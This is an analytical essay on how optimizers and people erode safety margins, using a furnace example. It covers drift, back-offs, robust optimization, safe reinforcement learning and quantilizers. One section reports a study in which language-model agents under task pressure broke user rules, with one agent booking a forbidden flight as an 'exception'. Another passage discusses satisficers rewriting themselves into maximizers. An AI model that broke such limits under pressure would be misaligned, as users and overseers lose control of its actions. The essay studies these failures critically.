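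The argument relies on earlier mathematical work about the difference between the proxy and the true goal. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme merit, choosing the highest-scoring models still finds good ones. If extreme errors are more common, the highest scores increasingly belong to models with large errors, and further optimization can make the true result worse.

Suppose engineers train furnace controllers and keep the one with the best simulated score. The controllers' true merits follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one controller in a thousand, a flaw in the simulator adds 10 points to the score regardless of merit. If the engineers choose from 10 controllers, the winner's true merit averages about 1.5. With 100 controllers, the average rises to about 2.3. With 1,000, it falls to about 1.4, because at least one controller probably benefits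 from the flaw and wins for that reason.

Maier and colleagues believe that harmful errors of this kind are a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because an objective leaves out so many things people care about. They acknowledge that the underlying results hold for specific families of probability distributions, and they present no experiment. Nobody can measure how common the extreme errors are, because the true goal can't be written down exactly. This uncertainty supports caution, but it also makes it hard to tell how likely harmful errors are in any particular application.

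Both sides accept that training sometimes misses its objective, so they disagree about what happens when it does. The navigation agents missed mostly on the unsafe side, and the language models in *BioBlue* sometimes missed by enormous amounts. The argument about Goodhart's law depends on more training making things worse, which neither result shows.

Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization, for example by stopping training early to leave a safety margin. Whether this works depends on where training starts. A furnace agent that begins at 485 °C and gradually learns to run hotter would have some margin left if the engineers stopped training early. The parking agent's cost spiked above 50 early in training, though its limit was at most 2.0, so stopping then could have left its developers with one of its most dangerous policies.

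## Comparing how fast the margin goes

Once an optimizer runs the furnace, the margin can shrink at three speeds. It drops suddenly when the engineers switch the optimizer on, shrinks again if somebody later relaxes a limit, and can change within a single job. We can infer little about one of these speeds from evidence about another.

### The jump, and what follows it

The crews average 485 °C. A controller with a penalty of 100 units for each hot day would go to 495.1 °C as soon as the engineers let it, perhaps within hours. Crews who let the average rise by one degree a year would take about ten years to get there. The refinery studies compare averages before and after the change, so they show the size of the rise but not how long it took.

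After the jump, if nobody changes the controller's objective, limits or model, and the furnace behaves as before, the average temperature will not drift. Next year's average will again be 495.1 °C, which is an advantage over crews who raise the temperature a little every year. But as the lining wears, the furnace fails at a lower temperature, so the margin shrinks even if the controller's average stays the same.

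Suppose a manager raises the stated limit from 500 to 510 °C. A controller that repeats its calculation every minute starts raising the temperature within a minute and settles at 505.1 °C. Crews who were comfortable at 485 °C might not raise it at all, because the old limit wasn't what stopped them. People can also respond quickly if they plan right up to a limit. A French employer who stops at 49 workers would presumably start hiring soon after the threshold moved to 60.

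An optimizer may also make people more likely to relax the limit. While the crews ran at 485 °C, raising the limit would not have increased profit, so nobody had much reason to ask for it. With the controller, each degree added to the limit adds one unit of profit a day, and the software can show the manager that figure. Drift would then happen mostly in the meetings where managers revise limits, and much less in the control room. No measurements support this inference from the arithmetic.

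### What speeds up and slows down human drift

Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients explain which way people drift. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), an article about hospitals, describes the feedback that determines how fast they drift. Organisations try to avoid accidents, and over time they come to accept a limit, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary, some way inside the real one. For the furnace, this limit might be an understanding among the crews that nobody goes above 495 °C.

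One feedback loop protects this line. Crossing it on purpose breaks the organisation's social norms, and people who notice they have crossed it try to get back immediately. They often describe this as a near miss.

Another feedback loop moves the line outward. Running close to the line saves money and effort, so people sometimes test it by going a little further, which Cook and Rasmussen call "flirting with the margin". Usually nothing happens, and after enough uneventful crossings people treat the old margin as normal territory. Long periods without accidents encourage this drift, while a painful, well-publicised accident usually moves the line back in one step. Cook and Rasmussen add that safety campaigns and other counter-pressures are hard to sustain while everything appears to be going well.

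Accidents are a poor way to slow the loss of safety margin. Brooker (2014), in a blog post applying Rasmussen's ideas to running software, points out that this method needs an accident to work and gives people no feedback between accidents.

People may also use up a new safety margin, as road users seem to do with better brakes. Cook and Rasmussen warned that creep might offset some of the safety that hospitals hoped to gain from information technology. Brooker is less sure that people compensate this way, noting that skiers who wear helmets do not seem to take significantly greater risks.

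A human organisation that has drifted slowly for years may also cross the safety boundary in an afternoon. In one large American hospital, a nurse could not send a surgical patient to the recovery room because it was full. One of the patients there was waiting for an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was waiting for a ward bed, and the patient in the ward bed was waiting for a relative to drive him home. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Cook and Rasmussen say that modern management techniques and information systems had removed the spare capacity that used to absorb such delays. Without it, a delay in taking one patient home can hold up another patient's surgery.

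In *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, Morrison and Wears (2017, published in a journal in 2021) built a system dynamics model of this kind of drift. A system dynamics model is a simulation in which quantities build up or run down over time and affect one another through feedback. Under pressure to improve performance, the simulated organisation shifts its idea of acceptable performance until it operates at very high risk of catastrophic failure. The simulations reproduced, in a variety of scenarios, the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described.

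Reproducing the verbal account in a simulation shows that the account is consistent, but it does not measure how many years a real organisation takes to lose its safety margin. The simpler model in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches* (2022) has the same weakness. It assumes that, without outside feedback, the share of tasks that people carry out unsafely rises toward a worst-case level. In the paper's example, the share starts at 28 per cent. How fast it rises is an input, because the modeller chooses both the worst-case level and the parameter that controls the decay.

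### Pressure within one job

A fixed policy can behave differently at the end of a job from the way it behaved at the start, because what it observes changes as time or money runs out. Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, propose a model of this for agents based on language models. In their model, pressure rises with

(work still required ÷ resources left) × urgency

Setbacks add to the work, while the resources keep running down. Urgency is a factor of 1 or more that grows when the user presses for a result. The agent then picks the action with the lowest loss, which is

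pressure × (chance that the action misses the goal) + λ if the action breaks a rule

Here λ is a fixed penalty, unrelated to the multiplier that training adjusts in constrained reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues conclude that once pressure exceeds λ, breaking the rule scores better than complying. This holds only if complying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to work. If complying has a 60 per cent chance of failure and breaking the rule has a 10 per cent chance, the pressure has to exceed 2λ.

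Suppose a furnace agent has 30 days to earn 150 units more than the plant would earn at 485 °C, which requires an average of 490 °C. If a fault holds the furnace at 485 °C for the first ten days, the agent needs to average 492.5 °C over the remaining 20. After 20 lost days it needs to average 500 °C, and after 21, nearly 502 °C. Breaking the limit may then score better, although nobody has changed the policy, the limit or the penalty.

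Jiang and colleagues also claim that pressure approaches infinity as the resources run out, even if nothing goes wrong. This doesn't follow from their ratio, because the remaining work falls too. An agent that runs the furnace at 490 °C from the first day needs five units a day throughout. Pressure builds in this model only if the agent faces setbacks, growing urgency or a target that was too tight from the start.

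Jiang and colleagues describe their equations as conceptual and not meant for numerical calculation, and they did not measure λ for any agent. They tested models on 1,000 cases in travel planning, web browsing, software tool use and medical advice, and compared results under low and high pressure. In these tasks the only feasible or efficient route broke a rule, such as a ban on flying when a trip was urgent. The table shows the average share of constraints each model satisfied and the share of cases counted as successes, including justified refusals.

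| Model | Constraints met, low pressure | Constraints met, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Every model met fewer constraints under high pressure. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as capable agents giving up safety to get results, which fits the results for GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two Qwen models also succeeded less often, so pressure may simply have made them worse at the tasks overall. The constraints for the travel tasks also include rules such as not repeating a restaurant, so a lower score there is not a sign of danger.

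Jiang and colleagues then hid the urgency from the part of the agent that plans. Gemini's drop shrank from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6. Repeating the safety rules in the instructions did not help GPT-4o, which then met 51.1 per cent of its constraints under high pressure.

The experiment provides little evidence about speed. Jiang and colleagues stress that the pressure they study builds up during a task, unlike pressure that a tester writes into a prompt. Yet they compared two levels of pressure that they had injected themselves, and they report no scores by step. One printed example does show a sequence, in which an agent has to reach Tokyo by 09:00 without flying. It searches for trains, finds that the fastest arrives five hours late, tries several alternatives and then decides to book a flight as an exception. The models are also old (GPT-4o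 came out in 2024), so these percentages may not describe current agents.

### Losing the near misses

Dobbe passes on Leveson's lesson that people can detect drift through leading indicators, which are signs that appear before an accident. For the furnace, a natural indicator is a day above 495 °C. The crews exceed that temperature on about 2.3 per cent of days, or roughly eight a year, so each one stands out and somebody will probably ask what happened.

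With the optimizer at 495.1 °C, the temperature passes 495 °C on about half of all days. The same alarm now sounds about 190 times a year, too often for any single alarm to be informative.

People can also track a gradual loss of margin as it happens. If the crews' average rose by one degree a year, the number of days above 495 °C would go from 8 to 13, 20, 29, 42 and then 58. A supervisor who kept count would have several years to object. With the optimizer, the number goes from 8 to 190 at once, and everyone attributes the increase to the new controller.

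The engineers can move the alarm to 499.1 °C, two standard deviations above the new average, so that it again sounds about eight times a year. But it would then give less than one degree of warning before the limit, compared with five degrees for the old alarm. The crews have about 16 near misses for every day above 500 °C, while the optimizer would have about two, so people would get far less practice at responding before the temperature exceeds the limit. If a heavier penalty kept the average at 493.4 °C, an alarm two standard deviations above it would produce more than 40 near misses for every day above 500 °C, though with only 2.6 °C of warning.

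Another remedy is to count how often the old alarm sounds, since a change in that rate would still reveal a shift in the average. But someone has to keep the count, and operators who hear an alarm every other day are more likely to switch it off.

### Measuring movement toward a limit

Software engineers have the same problem when they change a system many times a year. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes a monitor that records where a system stands relative to its declared limits and which way it last moved.

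His example is retries. When one program calls another and the call fails, the first program can try again. The retry may succeed, but it adds work, so engineers cap the share of attempts that are retries. In each of two test runs with a cap of 50 per cent, the monitor counted 100 first attempts and 20 retries, a share of 16.67 per cent, which left a margin of 33.33 percentage points. The share had just fallen to 16.67 per cent in one run and had just risen to it in the other, so an engineer who saw only the current figure could not tell whether the margin was growing or shrinking.

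The monitor also separates a moved limit from a moved system, using

change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share

When Krasnovsky cut the cap from 50 to 20 per cent, the distance to the first limit on the system's current path fell by 86 per cent, although the software was behaving exactly as before. When the furnace manager raises the limit to 510 °C and the controller raises the temperature to match, the recorded margin stays at 4.9 °C. Here too, logging changes in the limit and the temperature separately would show that the furnace is running ten degrees hotter.

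Comparisons over time also become unreliable when engineers split or replace components, because a counter may then measure something else. In eight recorded runs, a monitor that kept the original layout could assess only 129 of 362 cases, and it misjudged compliance with the cap in 48 of those 129. Monitors that tracked the changes assessed 304 cases, all correctly. Plain percentages did as well here as Krasnovsky's more elaborate geometry, so the improvement came from carefully recording what had changed.

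The distance to the limit doesn't measure time, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many days are left. Krasnovsky says he has not validated the projected paths as forecasts or linked the retry caps to actual service failures. He scripted the faults, and each run lasted a little over three minutes.

### The missing comparison

None of these works compares people and an AI system on the same task over time. A suitable experiment would give crews and a controller identical simulated furnaces and the same reward per degree, record the temperature every day, and raise the temperature limit halfway through. The experimenters could then count the days each side took to use up half of the increase. To be fair to the crews, the experiment would also have to include the managers who approve changes, because an optimizer that needs their approval can't raise the temperature any faster than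 they approve it.

Such an experiment would probably still be too short to catch human creep, which took decades with Alaska Airlines' greasing intervals. Plants that have already switched may have better evidence in their archives. An analyst with several years of readings from before and after the switch could compare the yearly trend under the operators with the trend under the controller, and mark every date when somebody changed a limit.

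## Writing a margin into the problem

The simplest way to give an exact optimizer a margin is to enter a lower limit. If it runs right up to a limit of 500 °C, entering 490 °C instead will make it stop there. Engineers call the difference between the stated limit and the figure in the program a *back-off*. Working out its size is harder, because the crews never had to explain what their 15 °C was for.

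### Calculating a back-off

The engineers have to ask the operators. In *Switching off*, Boder advises people who install predictive controllers to sit down with several shift operators and go through how they run the unit by hand, which limits they watch and what they do when one gets close. Boder, a control consultant, wants operators to leave the controller on, but the same conversation can reveal what an informal margin protects against.

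Suppose the crews say that the temperature varies from day to day and that nobody is sure at what temperature the lining fails. The engineers then estimate a standard deviation for each. They calculate 2 °C for the daily variation under automatic control from temperature readings, but the 4 °C for the failure limit has to come from the supplier's tests, the history of earlier linings and some guesswork.

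Somebody also has to decide how often the furnace may be too hot. This is a decision for management, since it weighs profit against damage. Say the company accepts 1 per cent of days. On a bell curve, 1 per cent of days lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, so

back-off = 2.33 × combined standard deviation

The back-off for daily variation alone is 4.7 °C, which puts the average at 495.3 °C. If the engineers also include uncertainty about the limit, the two standard deviations combine to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.5 °C. The back-off then rises to 10.4 °C and the average falls to 489.6 °C.

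That is still 4.6 °C above the crews, who also exceed the uncertain limit on about 1 per cent of days. So the optimizer can earn 4.6 more units a day at the same average risk. The gain comes from its steadier control and is real only if the crews' list was complete.

Even then, the two risks differ in kind. The chance that the real limit lies below the average temperature, so that most days are too hot, is about 1 in 200 with the optimizer at 489.6 °C. With the crews at 485 °C, it is about 1 in 11,000, and their 1 per cent consists mostly of scattered hot days. A company with one furnace might therefore ask to be 99 per cent sure that no more than 1 per cent of days are too hot. The engineers then have to add the two allowances, 9.3 °C for the limit and 4.7 °C for the daily variation. This gives an average of 486.0 °C, only one degree above the crews. (The crews themselves would have to run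 at about 479 °C to meet that standard.)

The last step is to check the calculation against real operation. If the daily standard deviation is 2 °C, a furnace run at 489.6 °C should pass 494.3 °C on about one day in a hundred, and the engineers can count those days. Counting days above 500 °C wouldn't help, because the furnace should almost never get that hot.

The 4 °C uncertainty in the limit is harder to check than the daily variation, because engineers have plenty of temperature readings but few ruined linings to learn from. It also matters more. If the daily variation is 13 per cent larger than the engineers thought, the back-off should grow by only 0.3 °C. If the uncertainty in the limit is 13 per cent larger, the back-off should grow by 1.1 °C.

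### Limits that must hold with a given probability

Mathematicians call a requirement like the company's a *chance constraint*. For a linear limit with uncertain coefficients *a*ⱼ, it reads

P(*a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*x*ₙ ≤ *b*) ≥ 1 − ε

where the *x*ⱼ are the quantities in the plan and ε is the accepted chance of breaking the limit. If the coefficients are independent and follow bell curves with averages *ā*ⱼ and standard deviations σⱼ, this is the same as

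*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + *z*√(σ₁²*x*₁² + … + σₙ²*x*ₙ²) ≤ *b*

with *z* = 2.33 for a chance of 1 per cent. The square-root term, multiplied by *z*, is the back-off. It depends on the plan, so the optimizer can reduce it by making less of whatever is most uncertain.

The size of the back-off depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. A standard inequality gives a back-off that is sufficient for every distribution with the same average and standard deviation, but for the furnace it is 44.5 °C, more than four times the bell-curve figure, and few companies would pay for it. So engineers usually assume a shape for the distribution, even though the back-off depends on the tail, where they have the least evidence.

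If each of ten independent limits has a 1 per cent chance of failing, at least one fails about 10 per cent of the time. To reduce the total to about 1 per cent, the engineers have to allow each limit only a 0.1 per cent chance, which raises *z* from 2.33 to 3.09.

### Protection against every error in a range

Planners who don't trust any probability distribution can ask for a plan that works for every error within a stated range. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Selected Topics in Robust Convex Optimization*, call the resulting problem the *robust counterpart* and trace the approach to Soyster's 1973 work.

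In the two-product plant, the mixers have 100 hours and each unit takes one hour. Suppose the plant knows the mixing time of the first product to within 0.02 hours, but the second product is new and its time could be off by 0.2 hours. The plan then has to meet an infinite number of limits, one for each possible pair of times. For a linear limit, they reduce to one. The worst case is that both products take as long as they can, so the robust counterpart is

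1.02*x* + 1.2*y* ≤ 100

More generally, if each coefficient can differ from *ā*ⱼ by up to *d*ⱼ, the limit becomes

*ā*₁*x*₁ + … + *ā*ₙ*x*ₙ + *d*₁|*x*₁| + … + *d*ₙ|*x*ₙ| ≤ *b*

The ovens still have 150 hours, and the products still earn 3 and 2. The best plan moves from (50, 50) to about (58, 34), and profit falls from 250 to 242. This plan should leave the mixers about 8 hours short of their limit. Those 8 hours follow from the stated ranges and from how much of each product the plant makes, so nobody had to choose them. The plant also shifts away from the new product, as a cautious manager might.

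The method doesn't protect a plan once the data leave the stated range. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list among its tacit assumptions that the planner takes responsibility for what happens only while the data stay inside that range. They also describe a variant for limits that a plan may break slightly. The limit must still hold inside the range, but outside it the violation may be at most a chosen multiple of the data's distance from the range. In the example, every hundredth of an hour that the new product takes beyond 1.2 hours adds 0.34 hours to the mixers' work. If the planner set that multiple at 30, the plant could make at most 30 units of the new product. This cap is meant to prevent plans in which tiny errors cause enormous violations, as happened in some of the 90 linear programs.

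The basic robust counterpart can also be too cautious, because it fixes every decision before more is known, even though in many problems some decisions can wait. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski say that finding the best rule for adjusting a plan is usually far beyond what computers can do, but that rules that make each decision a straight-line function of the data are often manageable. In the few applications reported when they wrote, mostly in inventory management, such rules could make plans much less conservative.

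The engineers could inspect the furnace lining and estimate its limit with a standard deviation of 1 °C. They would then run the furnace 5.2 °C below that estimate. Averaged over the possible inspection results, the furnace would run at 494.8 °C instead of 489.6 °C, with the same 1 per cent risk. The company should be willing to pay up to 5.2 units a day for the inspections.

### Choosing how much protection to buy

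When a limit contains many uncertain numbers, guarding against all their worst values at once makes the plan too cautious, because they will hardly ever all go wrong together. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim let the planner choose a number Γ between zero and *n*, the number of uncertain coefficients. The plan must then hold whenever no more than Γ of them take their worst values, so Γ = 0 gives the original problem and Γ = *n* gives full protection. The problem stays linear, so ordinary software can solve it.

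They also proved what happens if more than Γ coefficients go wrong. If the errors are independent and equally likely to fall either way, the probability that the plan breaks the limit is at most

exp(−Γ²/2*n*)

Suppose a workshop has 100 jobs, each estimated at 10 hours, give or take up to an hour. The total estimate is 1,000 hours, and full protection means reserving another 100. With Γ = 31, the workshop reserves 31 hours, and the formula gives a chance of at most 0.8 per cent that it will need more. Reserving the other 69 hours would protect only against that remaining chance.

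The saving depends on the jobs' delays being independent of one another. If one cause, such as a new machine, changes the length of every job by the same amount, and any delay or gain of up to an hour is equally likely, the 31 hours will be too few about one time in three. A planner who suspects a shared cause should add a separate allowance for it, because the formula doesn't account for it.

### Agents that stay cautious until they know the costs

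The methods so far need someone to estimate the uncertainties beforehand. A learning agent can measure them as it goes, but only by acting, and some of its actions may be unsafe. Cautious learning methods therefore start with a large back-off and reduce it as data arrive.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) starts from a policy already known to be safe. The agent estimates the cost of each action and adds an allowance that shrinks with the square root of the number of times it has tried that action. At first the allowances are so large that no policy would meet the limit, so the agent repeats the known safe one. Once it has enough data, it picks the most promising policy whose cost, including the allowances, is within the limit. The designer can make it as likely as they like that every policy the agent uses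 has an expected cost within the limit.

The agent can take a long time to move beyond the known policy. In a toy problem with ten states, three actions and ten steps per episode, suppose that policy's expected cost is 1 below the limit. With a 1 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, the formulas in the proof keep the agent on the known policy for more than 100 million episodes. A practical version would need much smaller allowances, and the proof would no longer cover it.

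If the designers know that a safe policy exists but don't have one, Liu and colleagues use a different algorithm, which tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks with each episode. The agent may break the limit early on, but its total violation stays below a fixed bound however long it runs. Safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones in that total, so the bound offers little protection if a single bad episode can destroy the furnace.

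Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build the caution from samples. Their agent doesn't know exactly how the system responds to its actions, so it draws a number of models that are all plausible given what it knows. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward under its average model, subject to

*J*C(π, model *m*) ≤ *d* − Δ for every sampled model *m*

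where Δ is a back-off for the gap between the true system and the nearest sample. As data come in, the agent trims the models to fit, and the requirement becomes less strict.

If engineers draw 20 possible temperature limits for the furnace from a bell curve around 500 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C, the lowest is about 492.5 °C on average. With 100 draws it is about 490 °C. To be safe under every draw, the furnace must stay below the lowest one, so drawing more samples widens the margin.

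The agent also has to learn, so Vignola and colleagues require each policy to pass through enough situations where the model is still uncertain. If the best-scoring safe policy already does so, the requirement changes nothing. If no safe policy meets the requirement, the agent stops exploring and keeps the best safe policy it has found.

They prove that, with high probability, the agent's policy keeps its expected cost within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes a known bound on the starting model's error and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under every model within that bound. Somebody therefore still has to supply this initial knowledge, and the guarantee fails if the bound is wrong. The final policy is close to the best only among those the agent can reach through gradual changes that stay safe. If a better way of running the plant lies beyond an unsafe region, the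 agent won't find it.

Vignola and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. The method stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average model exceeded the limit in both tasks. They also tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a tyre, where the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions. The agent started from recorded drives, earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed safe in three runs. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

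These results show that checking many models works better than checking one, but they are weaker evidence for the guarantee, because the car used a group of neural networks instead of the kind of model in the proof. The proof's back-off also grows with the square of the episode length, so for a furnace with 1,000-day episodes and an allowance of ten hot days, at least one sampled model would have to match the real furnace to within 0.00002 °C. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their proof can require many samples, and report that far fewer were enough in practice. The method also limits only the average cost, so it does not rule out episodes with very high costs, like the worst ones from other trained agents.

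### How a written margin goes wrong

A back-off covers only the errors included in its calculation. Suppose the calculation omits a thermometer error with a standard deviation of 5 °C. The optimizer at 489.6 °C then exceeds the real limit on about 6 per cent of days instead of the intended 1 per cent. The crews at 485 °C would have exceeded it on about 3 per cent. With the thermometer error included, a 1 per cent risk requires 484.4 °C, slightly below the crews' 485 °C. An engineer who finds that a calculated back-off is much smaller than the old margin should look for an omitted error before assuming that the crews were too cautious.

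Operators can put a margin back by tightening the controller's limits. Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024), in *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, studied this on a refinery's cracking unit, which turns heavy oil into lighter products. The unit's documentation gives a value for each limit, but operators can temporarily tighten or, less often, relax a limit to steady the plant during a disturbance. They should restore the documented value afterwards, but may forget.

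Vargan and colleagues studied 48 hours of operation. In the hour they describe in detail, they analysed seven binding limits, three of which operators had moved away from their documented values. One returned to normal after 12 hours, and the researchers recommended a closer look at the other two. The controller has dozens of variables, so a forgotten limit is hard to spot by eye. The researchers built a tool that uses shadow prices to list which limits to restore first, and the refinery now uses it.

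Such a list is useful, but it ranks the changes only by lost profit. An operator may have tightened a limit because of a leaking valve that nobody entered in the program, and the tool would still recommend restoring the limit. Recording a reason and an expiry date with each change would let an engineer tell an outdated precaution from one the plant still needs.

Temporary changes can accumulate until the optimizer has almost nothing left to do. Boder was once called in to examine a cracking unit's optimizer, which operators had kept switched off for quite a while. Over time they had narrowed most of the upper and lower limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, leaving it hardly any freedom. He says this is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers, though he gives no counts. It is roughly the reverse of Rasmussen's drift, since each tightening is easy to justify and nobody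 has a pressing reason to undo it.

Operators also switch controllers off because the model no longer fits the plant, because they missed the training, or because the program lacks a limit they care about. When one part of a large controller is faulty, they tend to switch off the whole controller. The back-off is sized for steady automatic control. If the crews take over at 489.6 °C and the daily standard deviation goes back to 5 °C, the furnace is too hot on about 5 per cent of days. The switch-off procedure should therefore include lowering the temperature to 485 °C before the crews take over.

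Some plants lock the limits so that operators can change only a few essential ones. Boder says this stops operators from tightening the limits until the controller has little room to act, and that if they switch it off instead, engineers have to deal with the underlying problem. He also says that few sites do this and that it may discourage good operators from thinking about the limits. Locking also removes a way for people to add protection that the designers forgot. A plant could preserve this option by letting operators tighten limits freely but requiring approval to relax them.

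Managers can relax a limit too. If the program contains only the figure 489.6, a manager years later can't tell that it already includes a margin of 10.4 °C, or why. The engineers can instead store the stated limit, the two standard deviations and the accepted risk, and let the software calculate the setting. A manager who wants a hotter furnace then has to claim that the lining is better understood or that control has improved, which others can check, or take responsibility for accepting more hot days.

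### The range Google allowed its cooling system

In one public example, Google gave a learning system in its data centres less room than it could have had. DeepMind (2016) reported that an earlier system had cut the energy used for cooling by 40 per cent in tests at a live data centre. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the earlier system made recommendations and the data centre managers decided whether to follow them. In 2018 Google let an algorithm control the cooling directly.

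*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the actions that would use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discarded low-confidence actions. The local control system checked the remaining actions against its own limits, and operators could take over at any time.

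The designers also deliberately restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller energy savings in return. Savings nevertheless rose from 12 to about 30 per cent in nine months. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to additional data, so most of it apparently came from better predictions inside the narrow range. (The 30 per cent measures energy per unit of cooling, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 40 per cent.)

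In the same article they said Google would widen the range as the technology matured, to save more energy. Relaxing the margin was a management decision, planned from the start. It could be reasonable, since more data should reduce the uncertainty that justified the narrow range. But the article gives no test that the system must pass before the range grows, and almost any amount of time would satisfy "as the technology matures".

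There seems to be no public record of whether Google went ahead. Data Centre Magazine (2026) says that human operators review and implement the recommendations of Google's system, and that more automation is planned. That is hard to reconcile with the system's direct control in 2018, so the magazine may be describing a different system or repeating old information. By contrast, Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) treats the permitted temperature and humidity as fixed and looks for energy savings in how much air the fans move. A better optimizer then saves energy without anyone widening the range.

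### Known boundaries or large margins

Rasmussen argued that running close to known boundaries may be safer than requiring excessive margins, because such margins are likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. He wanted organisations to make the boundaries visible and let people learn to cope near them. This might also make the work more efficient.

The furnace example supports part of this argument. Suppose the company demands a 20 °C margin but people erode it to anywhere between 20 °C and zero, with every value equally likely. The optimizer's furnace is then too hot on about 9 per cent of days on average, compared with 1 per cent for a 10.4 °C margin that everyone respects. The larger margin is still safer, though, if people give up less than 9.6 °C of it. So the argument depends on how much margins erode, which Rasmussen did not measure.

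Rasmussen had in mind margins that erode as people adapt to pressure. A large margin should last longer in software than as a rule for crews, because it shrinks only when somebody edits the limit. But if a manager with a production target can change the limit with one click, Rasmussen's objection applies in full.

His case for visible boundaries is stronger. Better knowledge of the lining allowed the furnace to run 5.2 °C hotter without added risk, and an operator who can see the real limit approaching has a reason to object when somebody wants to go past it. For an optimizer, though, a boundary is visible only if a sensor measures it and the program uses the reading. The crews might notice a change in the furnace's sound or the lining's colour, but the controller would keep running at 489.6 °C.

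To learn to cope near a boundary, people must also be able to approach it and back away. A driver can practise skidding in an empty car park. If the lining gives an hour's warning before it fails, crews and engineers could learn a lot from an occasional hot day. If it cracks without warning, nobody can learn from getting close, and the company needs a wide margin even with a very good estimate of the limit.

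## Limiting how hard the system optimizes

The furnace crews may have stayed at 485 °C for reasons they couldn't put into words or that only a retired colleague knew. A calculated back-off wouldn't account for those reasons. An engineer who suspects they exist can make the program stop searching before it finds the highest score.

### Stopping at good enough

A satisficing program, built on Simon's idea, might accept any setting above 480 °C. Like a satisficing crew, it leaves a margin only if it heats the furnace from cold. If it starts from the old optimizer's solution, it stays at 500 °C.

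Stuart Armstrong described a more serious problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post about programs that can rewrite themselves. A satisficer is designed to bring its expected score up to a set level. A maximizer of the same score has an expected score at least as high as a satisficer's, so turning into a maximizer is one way to reach the target. It may be the easiest way, because the program doesn't have to work out a complicated strategy first. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless very good rules stop them from becoming maximizers.

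One reply was that a satisficer whose expected score already meets its target has nothing to gain by becoming a maximizer. Armstrong answered that becoming one would also meet the target, while remaining a satisficer might not.

In one commenter's example, Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she is offered 9, but gets 10 if she turns those down. She would accept the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she first rewrites herself as a maximizer, she will hold out for the 10, which raises her expectation to the 9 she needs.

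Sally has to maximize only because she has just two prizes to choose from. Suppose the furnace program needs to average 480 °C, with an even chance that a fault will hold the furnace at 470. The program then has to plan on running at 490 if there is no fault, not at the limit of 500. It would have to run at the limit only if its target were 485, the highest average it could achieve. So a satisficer that plans ahead may aim above its target, but it needs to maximize only if the target is very demanding.

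In another reply, a commenter proposed building the stopping point into the score, so that paperclips beyond the ninth add nothing to it. Sally would then have no reason to rewrite herself. Armstrong said that such an agent is already a maximizer with a ceiling on its score, and the two agreed that they were mostly arguing about words.

Behaviour does depend, though, on whether the ceiling applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the number in each outcome. A gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of 10. An agent that only checks whether the expected number reaches 9 could accept this gamble, while an agent that counts at most 9 paperclips in any outcome would reject it and make nine.

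But the second agent can always try to become a little more certain that it has its nine. Similarly, a furnace program that gets no extra credit above 480 °C still loses credit on days when the temperature falls below that. Running hotter makes those days rarer, so if heat costs nothing, an exact optimizer with this capped score goes all the way to 500 °C.

### Choosing from what people already do

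Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people take and how often they take them. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best tenth, or whatever fraction the designer chooses.

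The crews' daily temperatures follow a bell curve with an average of 485 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C. Suppose the program scores one unit per degree, holds whatever temperature it picks, and has no information about the 500 °C limit, which represents a danger that nobody listed. The top tenth of the crews' settings starts at 491.4 °C and averages 493.8 °C. The quantilizer therefore scores an average of 8.8 units a day more than the crews.

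Its risk has a ceiling, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, derives from a simple property. If people take action *a* with probability *D*(*a*), and the quantilizer uses the best fraction *q* of their actions, then it takes *a* with probability

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*) / *q*

With *q* equal to one tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was. Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm that the action causes, measured as a number that is never negative. Adding up over all the actions gives

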